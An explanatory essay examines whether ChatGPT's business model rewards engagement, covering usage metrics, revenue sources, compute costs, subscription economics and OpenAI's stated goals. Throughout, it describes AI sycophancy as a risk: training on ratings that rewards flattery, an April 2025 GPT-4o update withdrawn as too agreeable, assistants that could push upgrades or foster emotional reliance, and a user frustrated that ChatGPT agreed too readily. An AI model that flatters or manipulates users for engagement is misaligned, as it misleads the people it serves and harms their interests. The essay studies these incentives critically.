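# Does ChatGPT's business model reward user engagement?

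## What counts as engagement, and how does ChatGPT earn money?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that takes a request in ordinary language and writes a reply. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. In 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to the agency report *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). So most users pay nothing for ChatGPT. Since February 2026 OpenAI has also sold advertising to companies that want to reach some of them.

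The worry about this arrangement comes from social media. A social network sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it usually earns more when people scroll for longer, and critics blame that incentive for products that are hard to stop using. A chatbot company with the same incentive could make its assistant more flattering or more talkative. OpenAI says that it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. That claim needs careful testing because time spent is only one of several measures of use, and a company can ignore it while pursuing another.

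### Measures of engagement

Engagement means how much and how often people use a product. Four measures of it matter for ChatGPT:

- **Time spent** is the number of minutes of use per person, per day or per session.
- **Messages per user** is the number of requests that an average person sends in a given period.
- **Return rate** is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month.
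- **Daily and weekly active users** are the numbers of distinct people who use the product in a day or in a week. Someone who asks a single question counts for as much as someone who types all afternoon.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose Anna asks ChatGPT one quick question every morning, while Ben opens the app only on Sundays, for a three-hour conversation.

| In one week | Anna | Ben |
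|---|---|---|
| Days with any use | 7 | 1 |
| Messages | 7 | 60 |
| Minutes | 14 | 180 |

Anna returns every day but spends almost no time, while Ben returns only one day in seven and accounts for 93% of the minutes. Suppose Ben replaces his Sunday session with Anna's habit. Total time falls from 194 minutes to 28, and messages fall from 67 to 14. Yet the average number of daily users rises from 1.14 to 2, and weekly users stay at 2. A manager would report growth or decline depending on whether they tracked daily users or minutes.

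A company could therefore keep a promise about time spent and still work hard to bring people back every day.

OpenAI publishes several of these kinds of figures. In a post from earlier in 2026, it offered as evidence of momentum that "total AI time spent" on ChatGPT was four times that of the next largest AI app. Citing this figure to investors and the public shows that OpenAI tracks time spent, but not that it designs ChatGPT to increase it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* relays OpenAI's statement of 31 July 2026 that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining. The increase may partly reflect a deepening habit, but people who lose interest leave, and if OpenAI averaged only over those who stayed, the figure would rise even if no one sent more messages.

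**Churn**, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given month, connects use to money. Small differences in churn compound. At 5% a month, 54% of an initial group still subscribe after a year, and at 10% only 28% do. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that subscriber defections remained a challenge for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

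**Conversion** is a free user's move to a paid plan. (Advertisers use the same word for a purchase or sign-up that follows an ad.) 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months* reports, from OpenAI's figures, that paying consumers made up more than 5% of weekly users early in 2026. This share also depends on how long subscribers stay, so it doesn't directly measure the conversion rate.

### Where the money comes from

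OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue, and they depend on consumer behavior to very different degrees.

- **Consumer subscriptions.** Individuals pay a fixed monthly fee for a plan such as Go, Plus or Pro. An extra conversation adds nothing to that month's fee. What consumers do still matters, because OpenAI gains when a free user converts and loses when a subscriber cancels.
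- **Advertising.** Companies pay to show ads to people on the free tier and on Go, a low-priced subscription. These people make up the vast majority of weekly users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). This source depends on consumer behavior most directly, since an ad needs a conversation to appear in.
- **Business plans.** Employers pay for their staff to use ChatGPT under plans that OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* names as Business Standard, Business Premium and Enterprise. Staff who never open the product give their employer a reason to drop it, but the buyer wants finished work and has little interest in long chats.
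- **The API.** An application programming interface lets software developers connect their own products to OpenAI's models. They pay by volume, which OpenAI measures in tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. Revenue here rises directly with use. The use, however, takes place in other companies' products, and consumers of ChatGPT have no part in it.

Enterprise sales now generate most of OpenAI's revenue, its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). He gave no exact split. Perez (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, reported from the same appearance that the enterprise share had previously been around 30% and that consumer revenue was still growing. Advertising revenue remains small, at about $1 billion a year at the end of August.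 So any incentive to increase consumer engagement applies to less than half of OpenAI's current revenue, though to nearly all of its users.

OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Annualized revenue, or run rate, usually means one month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI has not booked $50 billion in any year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person for revenue of $10 billion in the three months to September. OpenAI forecasts about $35 billion for 2026 as a whole, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). The three figures are compatible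 if sales grew quickly during the year.

Run rates still deserve some distrust. In late September 2026, several outlets put OpenAI's at about $70 billion, but on 8 October the Financial Times reported from investor documents that the company's own figure was close to $50 billion. *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*, a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, explains that OpenAI's investors had tried to build a number comparable with that of its rival Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI does not. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) gives a similar account from a person who told the broadcaster CNBC that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia.

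None of these revenue figures comes from published, audited accounts. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft stock-market registration in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*), but has since put off the listing until 2027.

The user numbers are unaudited too, and OpenAI decides what they include. The 100 million paying subscribers combine consumer and business subscriptions, and OpenAI gave no breakdown, according to the Russian trade outlet Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported the two groups separately, with more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Comparing the 50 million with the 100 million therefore doesn't show how much consumer subscriptions grew. The July count of one billion active users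 similarly combines several products, including the coding tool Codex, according to TechRepublic.

### What an answer costs

Extra use costs OpenAI more than it costs a social media company. Social media feeds mostly show posts that other people have already written, so showing one more costs the company very little. ChatGPT has to generate each reply one token at a time, and every token requires another round of calculation on expensive chips. Longer replies therefore cost more, and so do longer conversations, because the model must also process the earlier messages when it writes the next reply.

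The Israeli outlet ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026) draws the same contrast with traditional software, noting that everyday use of ChatGPT incurs computing costs, which grow as people use the advanced models more. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. That sum includes the costs of both training new models and running existing ones, so we can't work out the cost of a single answer from it.

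Because OpenAI pays to answer each message, more use raises profit only when it brings in more than it costs. If two subscribers pay the same monthly fee and both would have subscribed anyway, OpenAI makes less that month from the one who uses ChatGPT more. On the free tier without ads, each extra message is purely an expense, which OpenAI can justify only if it expects a subscription, an ad, or useful feedback later. On a social network, an extra minute of scrolling usually brings in more than it costs.

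### How use could reach the assistant's behavior

A commercial incentive can alter ChatGPT's answers only if people at OpenAI change the model or the product around it. They have two main tools for deciding how to change them.

The first is training, which starts with a model learning to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions are good. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers then have it write several answers to the same request, and each answer is given a score, known as a **reward signal**. A training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Scores can come from people who compare answers, a second model that imitates those people's judgments, automatic checks such as whether code runs, or the thumbs-up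 and thumbs-down buttons that users press.

Training of this kind reinforces whatever raises the score, including things that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a user submits a business plan with a serious mistake in its budget. If replies that point out the mistake average 3.9 out of 5 and replies that praise the plan average 4.2, training on those ratings will push the model toward praise. This is called **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A warm reply that also corrects the budget is not sycophantic.

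The other tool is the **A/B test**. The company gives a new version to randomly chosen users, leaves other users on the old one, and compares what the two groups do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Suppose one million people get each version, and 60.0% of the old group return within a week, compared with 60.6% of the new group. In groups of that size, luck typically produces a gap of about 0.07 percentage points, so a gap of 0.6 points is almost certainly real. A company with a billion users can therefore detect effects that no individual user would notice.

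The test doesn't show why more people came back. The new version may solve their problems better, or it may tell them what they like to hear, and either could produce the same return rate. Someone then has to decide whether to release it and how much weight to give the 0.6 points against other evidence.

### Dividing the question

Whether ChatGPT's business model rewards engagement is really three questions, which call for different evidence.

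The question has three parts. The first is whether revenue rises with use. This depends on prices, advertising terms and computing costs, and the answer may differ between a subscriber and a free user, or between an extra minute and an extra visit. The second is whether OpenAI bases decisions on measures of use. A company can have an incentive without acting on it, so the evidence here has to come from OpenAI's targets, release decisions and staff. The third is whether those decisions change how the assistant behaves, which has to be tested by comparing versions of the model or running experiments with users.

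Whether OpenAI profits from engagement, how it pursues engagement, and whether ChatGPT flatters users are separate questions. OpenAI could profit from daily visits and pursue them only by making ChatGPT more useful. ChatGPT could also become flattering for reasons unrelated to revenue, since training on people's ratings can produce sycophancy even in a model that generates no revenue.

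## What does OpenAI say it optimizes ChatGPT for?

OpenAI says that it judges ChatGPT by whether people accomplish what they came to do, and that it does not optimize for time spent. It also says it tracks whether people return. Most of the disagreement about OpenAI's claim is over how to interpret those return visits.

### The statements in date order

OpenAI's earliest relevant statement, on flattery, appeared in February 2025 in an expanded version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI wanted them to act "like a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", as quoted by The Decoder. Two months later it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and soon withdrew it as too agreeable. The rule against flattery was already written when this happened, so OpenAI's written rules are weak evidence of what its models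 do.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) gives the fullest account of the company's goals. OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about "time spent or clicks". It also pays attention to whether they "return daily, weekly, or monthly", which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It added: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." OpenAI linked these goals to revenue, arguing that people will "subscribe for the long haul" if ChatGPT really helps them. The same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

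About ten days later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made the commercial argument in Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* (2025), an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder. He said OpenAI did not have "any particular incentive for you to maximize the time you spend in the product". He said the product was free, "if you like it, you subscribe", and there was "no other angle there". But he declined to rule out advertising in the same interview. According to The Verge's news item *The head of ChatGPT won’t rule out adding ads*, he said ChatGPT might not be "an ads-y product", but he wanted to keep the option.

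That September OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to the Model Spec. In the version dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant not to pursue any goal beyond its instructions, and the first forbidden goal it lists is "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In a sample conversation, a free user with little money asks about upgrading. The approved reply suggests that the free plan may be enough, and the disapproved one urges the user to buy Plus. Elsewhere OpenAI tells the assistant not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant". In October OpenAI also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which, according to its *Model Release Notes*, discourages behavior that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". Both new sections have root authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override them.

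On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements. Its principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) include a promise that ads would not influence answers and the statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also says there that it puts user trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI reaffirmed these principles on 26 March 2026, when it described its advertising pilot as "guided by our ads principles" and reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without giving the numbers. It revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. The changes it listed cover teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in users' questions, and honesty about what the assistant can do, but not time spent or return visits.

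### What the claim rules out

Between August and January, OpenAI's claim became firmer but narrower. In August, OpenAI said that it "cared more" about finished tasks than about minutes and clicks, which doesn't rule out caring somewhat about minutes. In January, it said that it does not optimize for time spent, but it no longer mentioned clicks.

The reasoning behind the claim changed too. In August, Turley argued that OpenAI had nothing to gain from longer sessions because subscriptions were its only way to earn money from ChatGPT's users. Five months later, the company announced a second way, advertising. Users of the ad-supported plans then had to rely on OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent, whether or not longer sessions had become profitable. Even if that promise is sincere, it is weaker evidence than a lack of motive, because a company can drop a promise when it runs short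 of money.

OpenAI doesn't define "optimize" in either post. Not optimizing for time spent could mean that time spent is never part of the reward signal in training, that staff ignore it when they use A/B test results to decide on a release, or that no team has a target for it. OpenAI could keep time spent out of training and still prefer the version with longer sessions when it chooses what to release.

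The claim doesn't cover return visits, the number of users or subscriptions. OpenAI openly treats return visits as a sign of success and expects subscriptions to follow from them. In a post about its business model, it reported that daily and weekly active users "continue to produce all-time highs" and credited a "flywheel" that includes products and monetization. An internal target for daily users would therefore be consistent with everything quoted above.

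Time spent in ChatGPT can also rise without anyone aiming for it. Suppose OpenAI tests ten versions of a model, and the versions that bring more people back also tend to lead to longer conversations. If staff choose a version based only on its return rate, conversations will probably get longer.

The Model Spec governs what the assistant may aim at within a conversation, so it doesn't close this gap. OpenAI's list of forbidden goals includes revenue but not engagement, although the ban on "any additional goals" is broad enough to cover it. The larger limitation is that a model can increase engagement without having it as a goal. If OpenAI keeps whichever version people return to most, that version will have the traits that bring people back, regardless of its instructions about goals. OpenAI also acknowledges in the October text that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

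### Does a return visit show that ChatGPT was useful?

Usefulness is probably the most common reason people return to a tool that answers questions. But they may also open ChatGPT out of habit, or because it has months of their saved conversations and preferences that a rival product lacks. Others may have no good alternative, such as a tutor or doctor they can afford.

Of these causes, OpenAI has had the clearest warning about attachment. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users wrote on Reddit that they had lost their only friend. Heath read several of these posts to Turley, who said he had been surprised by how strongly people felt about one particular model. He called such friendships a "side effect" and said that they didn't feel like something he had wanted to build. But a user who came back every evening to talk to their only friend would have looked like a success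 by return rate, the measure that OpenAI had described the week before.

OpenAI then gave GPT-4o back to Plus subscribers, although Turley said overall usage was growing and the old model cost money to run. So OpenAI wasn't simply following its aggregate numbers, but the decision can be read in more than one way. It kept a group of committed paying customers, and Turley explained that a good product has to serve its power users as well as average ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

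*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model that helps show how far time spent and visits can mislead a platform. Its example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away. Online platforms often act like a host who refills the bowl because it is empty, and the paper shows that this can harm users even when the platform's only aim is to make them happy.

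In the model each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as what the person really wants. The user consumes items one after another. The original setting is a feed of posts or videos, but for ChatGPT an item can be one exchange, meaning a message and its reply. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an exchange to the considered self while the user still has something to gain.
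- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do with that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each exchange, that the user still has something to gain. Once the user is done, further exchanges in that session are worth nothing.
- *p* is the probability that an exchange appeals to the impulsive self, which then carries on automatically.

Whenever the impulsive self stays quiet, the considered self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes into account the time that it expects to waste. An average session then contains 1/(1 − *q*) worthwhile exchanges, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) exchanges made on impulse alone. Each worthwhile exchange gains the user *v* − *W*, and each impulsive one costs *W*. The value of a visit is therefore

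(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the user visits only if this is above zero.

This invented example, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, compares an original assistant with one that offers more and two that are harder to stop using.

| Version | *q* | *p* | Worthwhile exchanges | Impulsive exchanges | Session length | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
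| More useful | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Most tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The "more useful" and "more tempting" versions both lengthen the session from six exchanges to nine, but the first raises the value of a visit by 3 and the second lowers it by 3. Session length alone can't distinguish them, so OpenAI is right to distrust time spent as a measure of value.

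Return visits are a better measure, but only in the extreme case. This user gives up on the "most tempting" version, because a visit would leave them worse off, and keeps returning to the other three. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which engagement climbs steadily until the user quits "cold turkey". OpenAI could infer from a steady return rate that a visit is still worth something to this person, but not that an update had just removed three quarters of its value.

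The return rate is more informative when there are many users, because people differ in what else they could be doing. A busy person with *W* = 1.3 would return to the original version, where a visit is worth 2.2 to them, but not to the "more tempting" one, where it is worth −1.7. OpenAI would see busy people leaving and could respond. But someone with few alternatives, at *W* = 0.5, would return even to the "most tempting" version, where a visit is worth 3 to them, compared with 7 in the original.

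So return visits are least informative about the people with the fewest alternatives. This is awkward for OpenAI because Turley named "people who don't have a resource or someone to talk to" among the people ChatGPT could help most.

The model fits a chatbot imperfectly. A feed can start the next video by itself, while a ChatGPT user has to think of something to type, so impulse probably plays a smaller part, though an enticing offer at the end of a reply would narrow the difference. A more serious problem is the model's assumption that people decide deliberately when to visit. If they open ChatGPT by reflex, the return rate has the same flaw as minutes spent, and a product that strengthens the reflex will look more useful than it is.

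### The case for watching return over months

OpenAI's best defense is that it is much harder to keep users returning for months without helping them than to keep them chatting for a few more minutes. A flattering reply may prolong a conversation, but if it leads the user into a bad business decision, they have time to notice and resent it over the following months. Subscribers also see a monthly charge, which gives them a regular occasion to consider whether ChatGPT is worth paying for. Turley made a related point when he told Heath that decisions based on very near-term metrics usually "run a product into the ground".

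A little evidence supports this view. A summary of a podcast interview with Turley, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), reports that people who stop using ChatGPT often return months later, when they discover new uses for it. Habit can't easily explain their return, since they had lost the habit. But the summary gives no figures, and people might also return because of publicity or improvements to the product.

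The defense is much weaker over short periods than over long ones. OpenAI's August post listed daily, weekly and monthly return together, and a reminder or a cliffhanger can bring a user back tomorrow about as easily as it can keep them for ten more minutes today. The defense also depends on users eventually finding out when ChatGPT has served them badly. They will usually learn that its code doesn't run. But if ChatGPT wrongly assures someone that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault, they may never learn otherwise and may remember the conversation as very helpful.

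### What an outsider could check

OpenAI most often reports weekly active users, but that figure doesn't show what it optimizes ChatGPT for. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* calls the choice "curious", since most consumer products report monthly users, and names only Apple's App Store as another large product that reports weekly ones. A count of users for any period also combines people who stayed with people who just arrived. A service that starts with 100 users would report 110 whether it kept 90 and gained 20 or kept 60 and gained 50.

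Retention by starting month would be better. For example, OpenAI could publish what share of the people who first used ChatGPT in January were still using it one, three, six and twelve months later. This would show whether people stay, but not why they stay or how OpenAI chooses between versions of the model.

To check the claim about time spent, an outsider would need the results of the A/B tests behind major updates. For each update, OpenAI could publish the change in minutes per user, the change in 90-day return, and what randomly chosen users said when asked some weeks later whether a particular conversation had helped them. The users' later answers matter most because people can judge a conversation more carefully once the impulse has passed. A single update that lengthened sessions and worsened these judgments could be a mistake, but if OpenAI repeatedly released such updates, its claim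 would be hard to believe. Regularly releasing updates that shortened sessions and improved later judgments would be good evidence for the claim. An independent auditor would have to confirm that the list of updates was complete, because OpenAI could otherwise leave out unfavorable results.

OpenAI already discloses some of what guides its decisions about ChatGPT. In its release notes, it said it had shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem by default after it "observed users prefer faster responses", and that it bases such changes on continuing experiments. It did not say there how it had measured the preference. In March 2026, OpenAI also published a set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can detect a model that flatters users or pushes them to upgrade, but they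 can't show which metrics OpenAI's staff saw when they decided to release it.

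## Do subscriptions reward heavier use?

ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay a flat $20 a month, so OpenAI profits most in a given month from those who use the product least. But people who rarely use a product tend to cancel it. Heavier use therefore raises OpenAI's profit only if the fees from longer subscriptions exceed the cost of the extra computing.

### The trade-off between computing costs and cancellations

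A simple formula captures both effects:

expected profit per subscriber = (price − cost per message × messages per month) ÷ monthly churn

The part in brackets is what OpenAI keeps from one month's fee. Dividing that amount by churn is the same as multiplying it by the number of months an average subscriber stays. If 5% cancel each month, the average stay is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 months.

Suppose, for illustration, that the price is $20, that each message costs OpenAI 1 cent, and that people who use ChatGPT more are less likely to cancel.

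| Messages a month | Monthly churn | Profit per month | Average stay | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8% | $17 | 12.5 months | $212.50 |
| 900 | 5% | $11 | 20 months | $220 |
| 1,500 | 4% | $5 | 25 months | $125 |

Increasing use from 300 messages to 900 reduces monthly profit by 35% but churn by 37.5%, so OpenAI earns slightly more in total from the subscriber. Increasing it from 900 to 1,500 reduces monthly profit by 55% and churn by only 20%, so OpenAI earns $95 less. More use raises total profit as long as it lowers churn by a larger percentage than it lowers monthly profit. Eventually it stops doing so, because each message adds the same cost while churn has less and less room to fall.

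That point moves when the cost of computing changes. With the same price and churn rates, expected profit per subscriber would be:

| Cost per message | 300 messages | 900 messages | 1,500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $175 | $40 | −$250 |
| 1 cent | $212.50 | $220 | $125 |
| 0.5 cents | $231.25 | $310 | $312.50 |
| 0.2 cents | $242.50 | $364 | $425 |

OpenAI earns the most from the lightest user when a message costs it more than about 1.05 cents, and from the heaviest user when a message costs it less than about 0.51 cents. Cheaper computing therefore gives OpenAI more reason to encourage heavy use, even if its prices and customers stay the same.

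The formula leaves out salaries, marketing and the cost of training new models. More seriously, the example treats heavy use as the cause of low churn. A programmer who needs ChatGPT at work sends many messages and keeps paying because of that need. If OpenAI got a casual user to send more messages by ending each reply with a tempting offer, it would pay for the extra replies without giving that person the programmer's reason to keep subscribing.

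The pattern of use matters as well as the amount. At 1 cent per message, Anna's one quick question every morning in the earlier example would cost OpenAI about 30 cents a month, while Ben's long Sunday sessions would cost about $2.60. If a daily habit keeps people subscribed at least as well as a long weekly session, Anna is the more profitable customer. A flat fee therefore gives OpenAI a reason to want frequent, short visits. This fits OpenAI's stated preference for return visits over time spent, and a subscription business loses very little by ignoring time spent.

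### What subscribers cost OpenAI

In early January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. He wrote that people were using it "much more than we expected" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*). *OpenAI Is Losing Money on ChatGPT Pro Plan, Says CEO* (TelecomTalk, 2025) reports that Altman had chosen the price himself and thought OpenAI "would make some money". A high price with generous limits probably attracts people who intend to use the product heavily, so the plan's customers were unlikely to resemble average users.

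Computing costs have since fallen relative to revenue. OpenAI tracks a "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025, according to a person with knowledge of the company's finances cited by Muppidi in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*.

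Audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* also show OpenAI's cost of revenue falling relative to sales, from 72 cents per dollar of sales in 2024 ($2.65 billion on $3.7 billion) to 57 cents in 2025 ($7.5 billion on $13.07 billion). Cost of revenue usually covers more than computing for paying users, which may be why it is higher than the compute margin would suggest.

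These figures suggest that cost limits use less than it did, but they don't show how much OpenAI spends to serve a Plus subscriber. The compute margin is an average across consumers, companies and developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $4 billion running its models while GPT-5 was in service, but that sum covers both paid and free users.

The most detailed estimates for individual plans come from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI computing. It ran long coding and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, until it reached each plan's weekly limit. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that OpenAI starts to lose money on Plus when a subscriber uses more than 11.4% of the allowance, and on the most expensive Pro plan above 5.7%.

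The $14,000 in that headline is what a developer would pay for the same work through the API, and OpenAI's cost is lower. At 5.7% use, the API price would be about $800. If the $200 fee just covers OpenAI's cost at that level of use, SemiAnalysis must have put that cost at about a quarter of the API price. A fully used $200 plan would then cost OpenAI about $3,500 a month, still far more than the fee.

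Ordinary conversation costs OpenAI much less than running agents, which can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt, according to TechSpot. The cost per message in the formula therefore varies enormously with the kind of message. OpenAI has a much stronger financial reason to restrain a subscriber whose agents write software all day than one who spends the evening chatting.

### How long subscribers stay

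The latest retention figures come from emailed receipts. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows 40,857 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025 but not for Claude, Anthropic's rival assistant. Six months later, 80.4% of them still subscribed to ChatGPT, an average churn of about 3.6% a month.

True churn is probably higher. YipitData counts direct subscribers as active for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation, and it acknowledges that it misses some cancellations. The group also includes long-standing customers, who are past the early months when many people cancel.

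Earlier estimates of retention were worse for OpenAI. The data company Earnest Analytics found that ChatGPT Plus kept 71% of subscribers after six months, the highest share among AI services (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*, January 2025). In December 2023, when OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers, Appfigures (2023) used about two weeks of app data to estimate that 14% of subscription revenue was not renewing. Because their methods differ so much, these estimates can't show how much retention has improved.

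Because most Plus subscribers already stay from month to month, getting them to use ChatGPT more would have to reduce churn a lot to be profitable. By a rough calculation, if a subscriber costs OpenAI $6 a month, as the average compute margin would imply, and monthly churn is 3.6%, the expected profit over the whole subscription is about $390 before other costs. If OpenAI doubled that person's use, and the cost doubled with it, churn would have to fall to about 2% for OpenAI to break even on the change.

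None of these sources compares the retention of heavy and light users. OpenAI can make that comparison from its own records, and it can run A/B tests to see whether a feature that increases use also reduces cancellations. Without such results, an outsider can't tell which row of the illustrative tables is closest to the truth.

### Free users and usage limits

About 8.5% of weekly users were paying for ChatGPT in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Turley told Heath that he saw free users as "a funnel" for finding people willing to pay. He also said that ChatGPT's newest groups of users were producing at least as much subscription revenue as earlier ones, although newer groups normally produce less as a product matures.

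A free user can therefore be worth serving at a loss. Suppose a free user sends 100 messages a month for a year, each message costs OpenAI 1 cent, and a subscriber is worth $220. OpenAI spends $12 on the free user over the year. It recovers that money without any advertising if 5.5% of such users eventually subscribe. One extra message a day would add $3.65 to the year's cost, and would pay for itself if it raised the chance of subscribing by about 1.7 percentage points. Finding a few more uses for the product might well raise a newcomer's chance by that much, but it probably wouldn't for someone who has used it for two years without paying.

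Usage limits make this calculation more favorable to OpenAI. They cap what it can lose on any one person, and they let it offer an upgrade when someone wants to continue and can't. Only people who use ChatGPT heavily see that offer, so heavy use still costs OpenAI money but also helps it find customers for the next plan.

OpenAI introduced the subscription to limit use. Turley told Heath that the company needed a way of "turning away demand" when it could not keep the site running. By March 2026 he doubted that flat fees could last. He said an unlimited plan might be like "an unlimited electricity plan", according to Mint's *OpenAI VP hints ChatGPT ‘unlimited’ era may be coming to an end*. Altman had recently described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter".

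In November 2026, OpenAI announced one shared allowance for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, as TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* reported. Harder tasks use up more of the allowance. Later that month, the company said it had mistakenly undercharged for its newest models, so subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster on GPT-6.2 Sol. Malik adds in *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage* that OpenAI compensated subscribers with a "banked reset", which refills an allowance once.

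One subscriber complained on Reddit that seven minutes of work had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. A single complaint is weak evidence of typical use, but it illustrates the risk that customers who run into tight limits will switch to a competitor instead of buying a more expensive plan.

Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT's quick "Instant" models don't count toward the shared allowance, which limits the work that costs OpenAI most. The flat fee still covers these conversations, each reply costs OpenAI little, and keeping the subscriber is worth more than the computing costs. If subscriptions give OpenAI a reason to encourage a habit of conversation, that reason is strongest for this kind of use.

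The move to cheaper plans has the opposite effect. At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that Plus would shrink from 44 million subscribers to 9 million during the year while Go grew from 3 million to 112 million, according to a report by The Information quoted in *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* (Zitron, 2026). Go costs $8 a month in the United States and about $5 in countries such as India. In November, OpenAI had about 100 million paying customers of all kinds, so Go had not reached the forecast 112 million.

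At $8 a month, the illustrative subscriber who sends 900 messages, each costing OpenAI 1 cent, loses the company $1 a month. The total loss grows for as long as the person stays subscribed. OpenAI can fix that with cheaper models, tighter limits or another source of income from the same person, such as the advertising in Go.

### Does the fee align OpenAI with its subscribers?

OpenAI says that its goals match its users'. Turley went further, telling Heath, "In no case is our incentive not to give good life advice." He contrasted OpenAI with social media companies, whose business he saw as working against doing the right thing.

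This argument is strong because subscribers can cancel, and there is some evidence that they do. YipitData also followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. By the end of June, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. YipitData cautions that this doesn't show Claude caused the cancellations. Still, many customers who could compare the two products directly chose to keep only one, and most of them dropped ChatGPT.

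Subscribers can also be profitable without using ChatGPT much. The New York Times followed a woman it called Ayrin, who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona and taken out the $200 plan in December. By the end of March she was "barely using" it, according to an excerpt on the data blog FlowingData, but she kept paying. She had grown close to a man she met among other people with AI partners, and she was frustrated that ChatGPT agreed with her too readily when she wanted it to push back.

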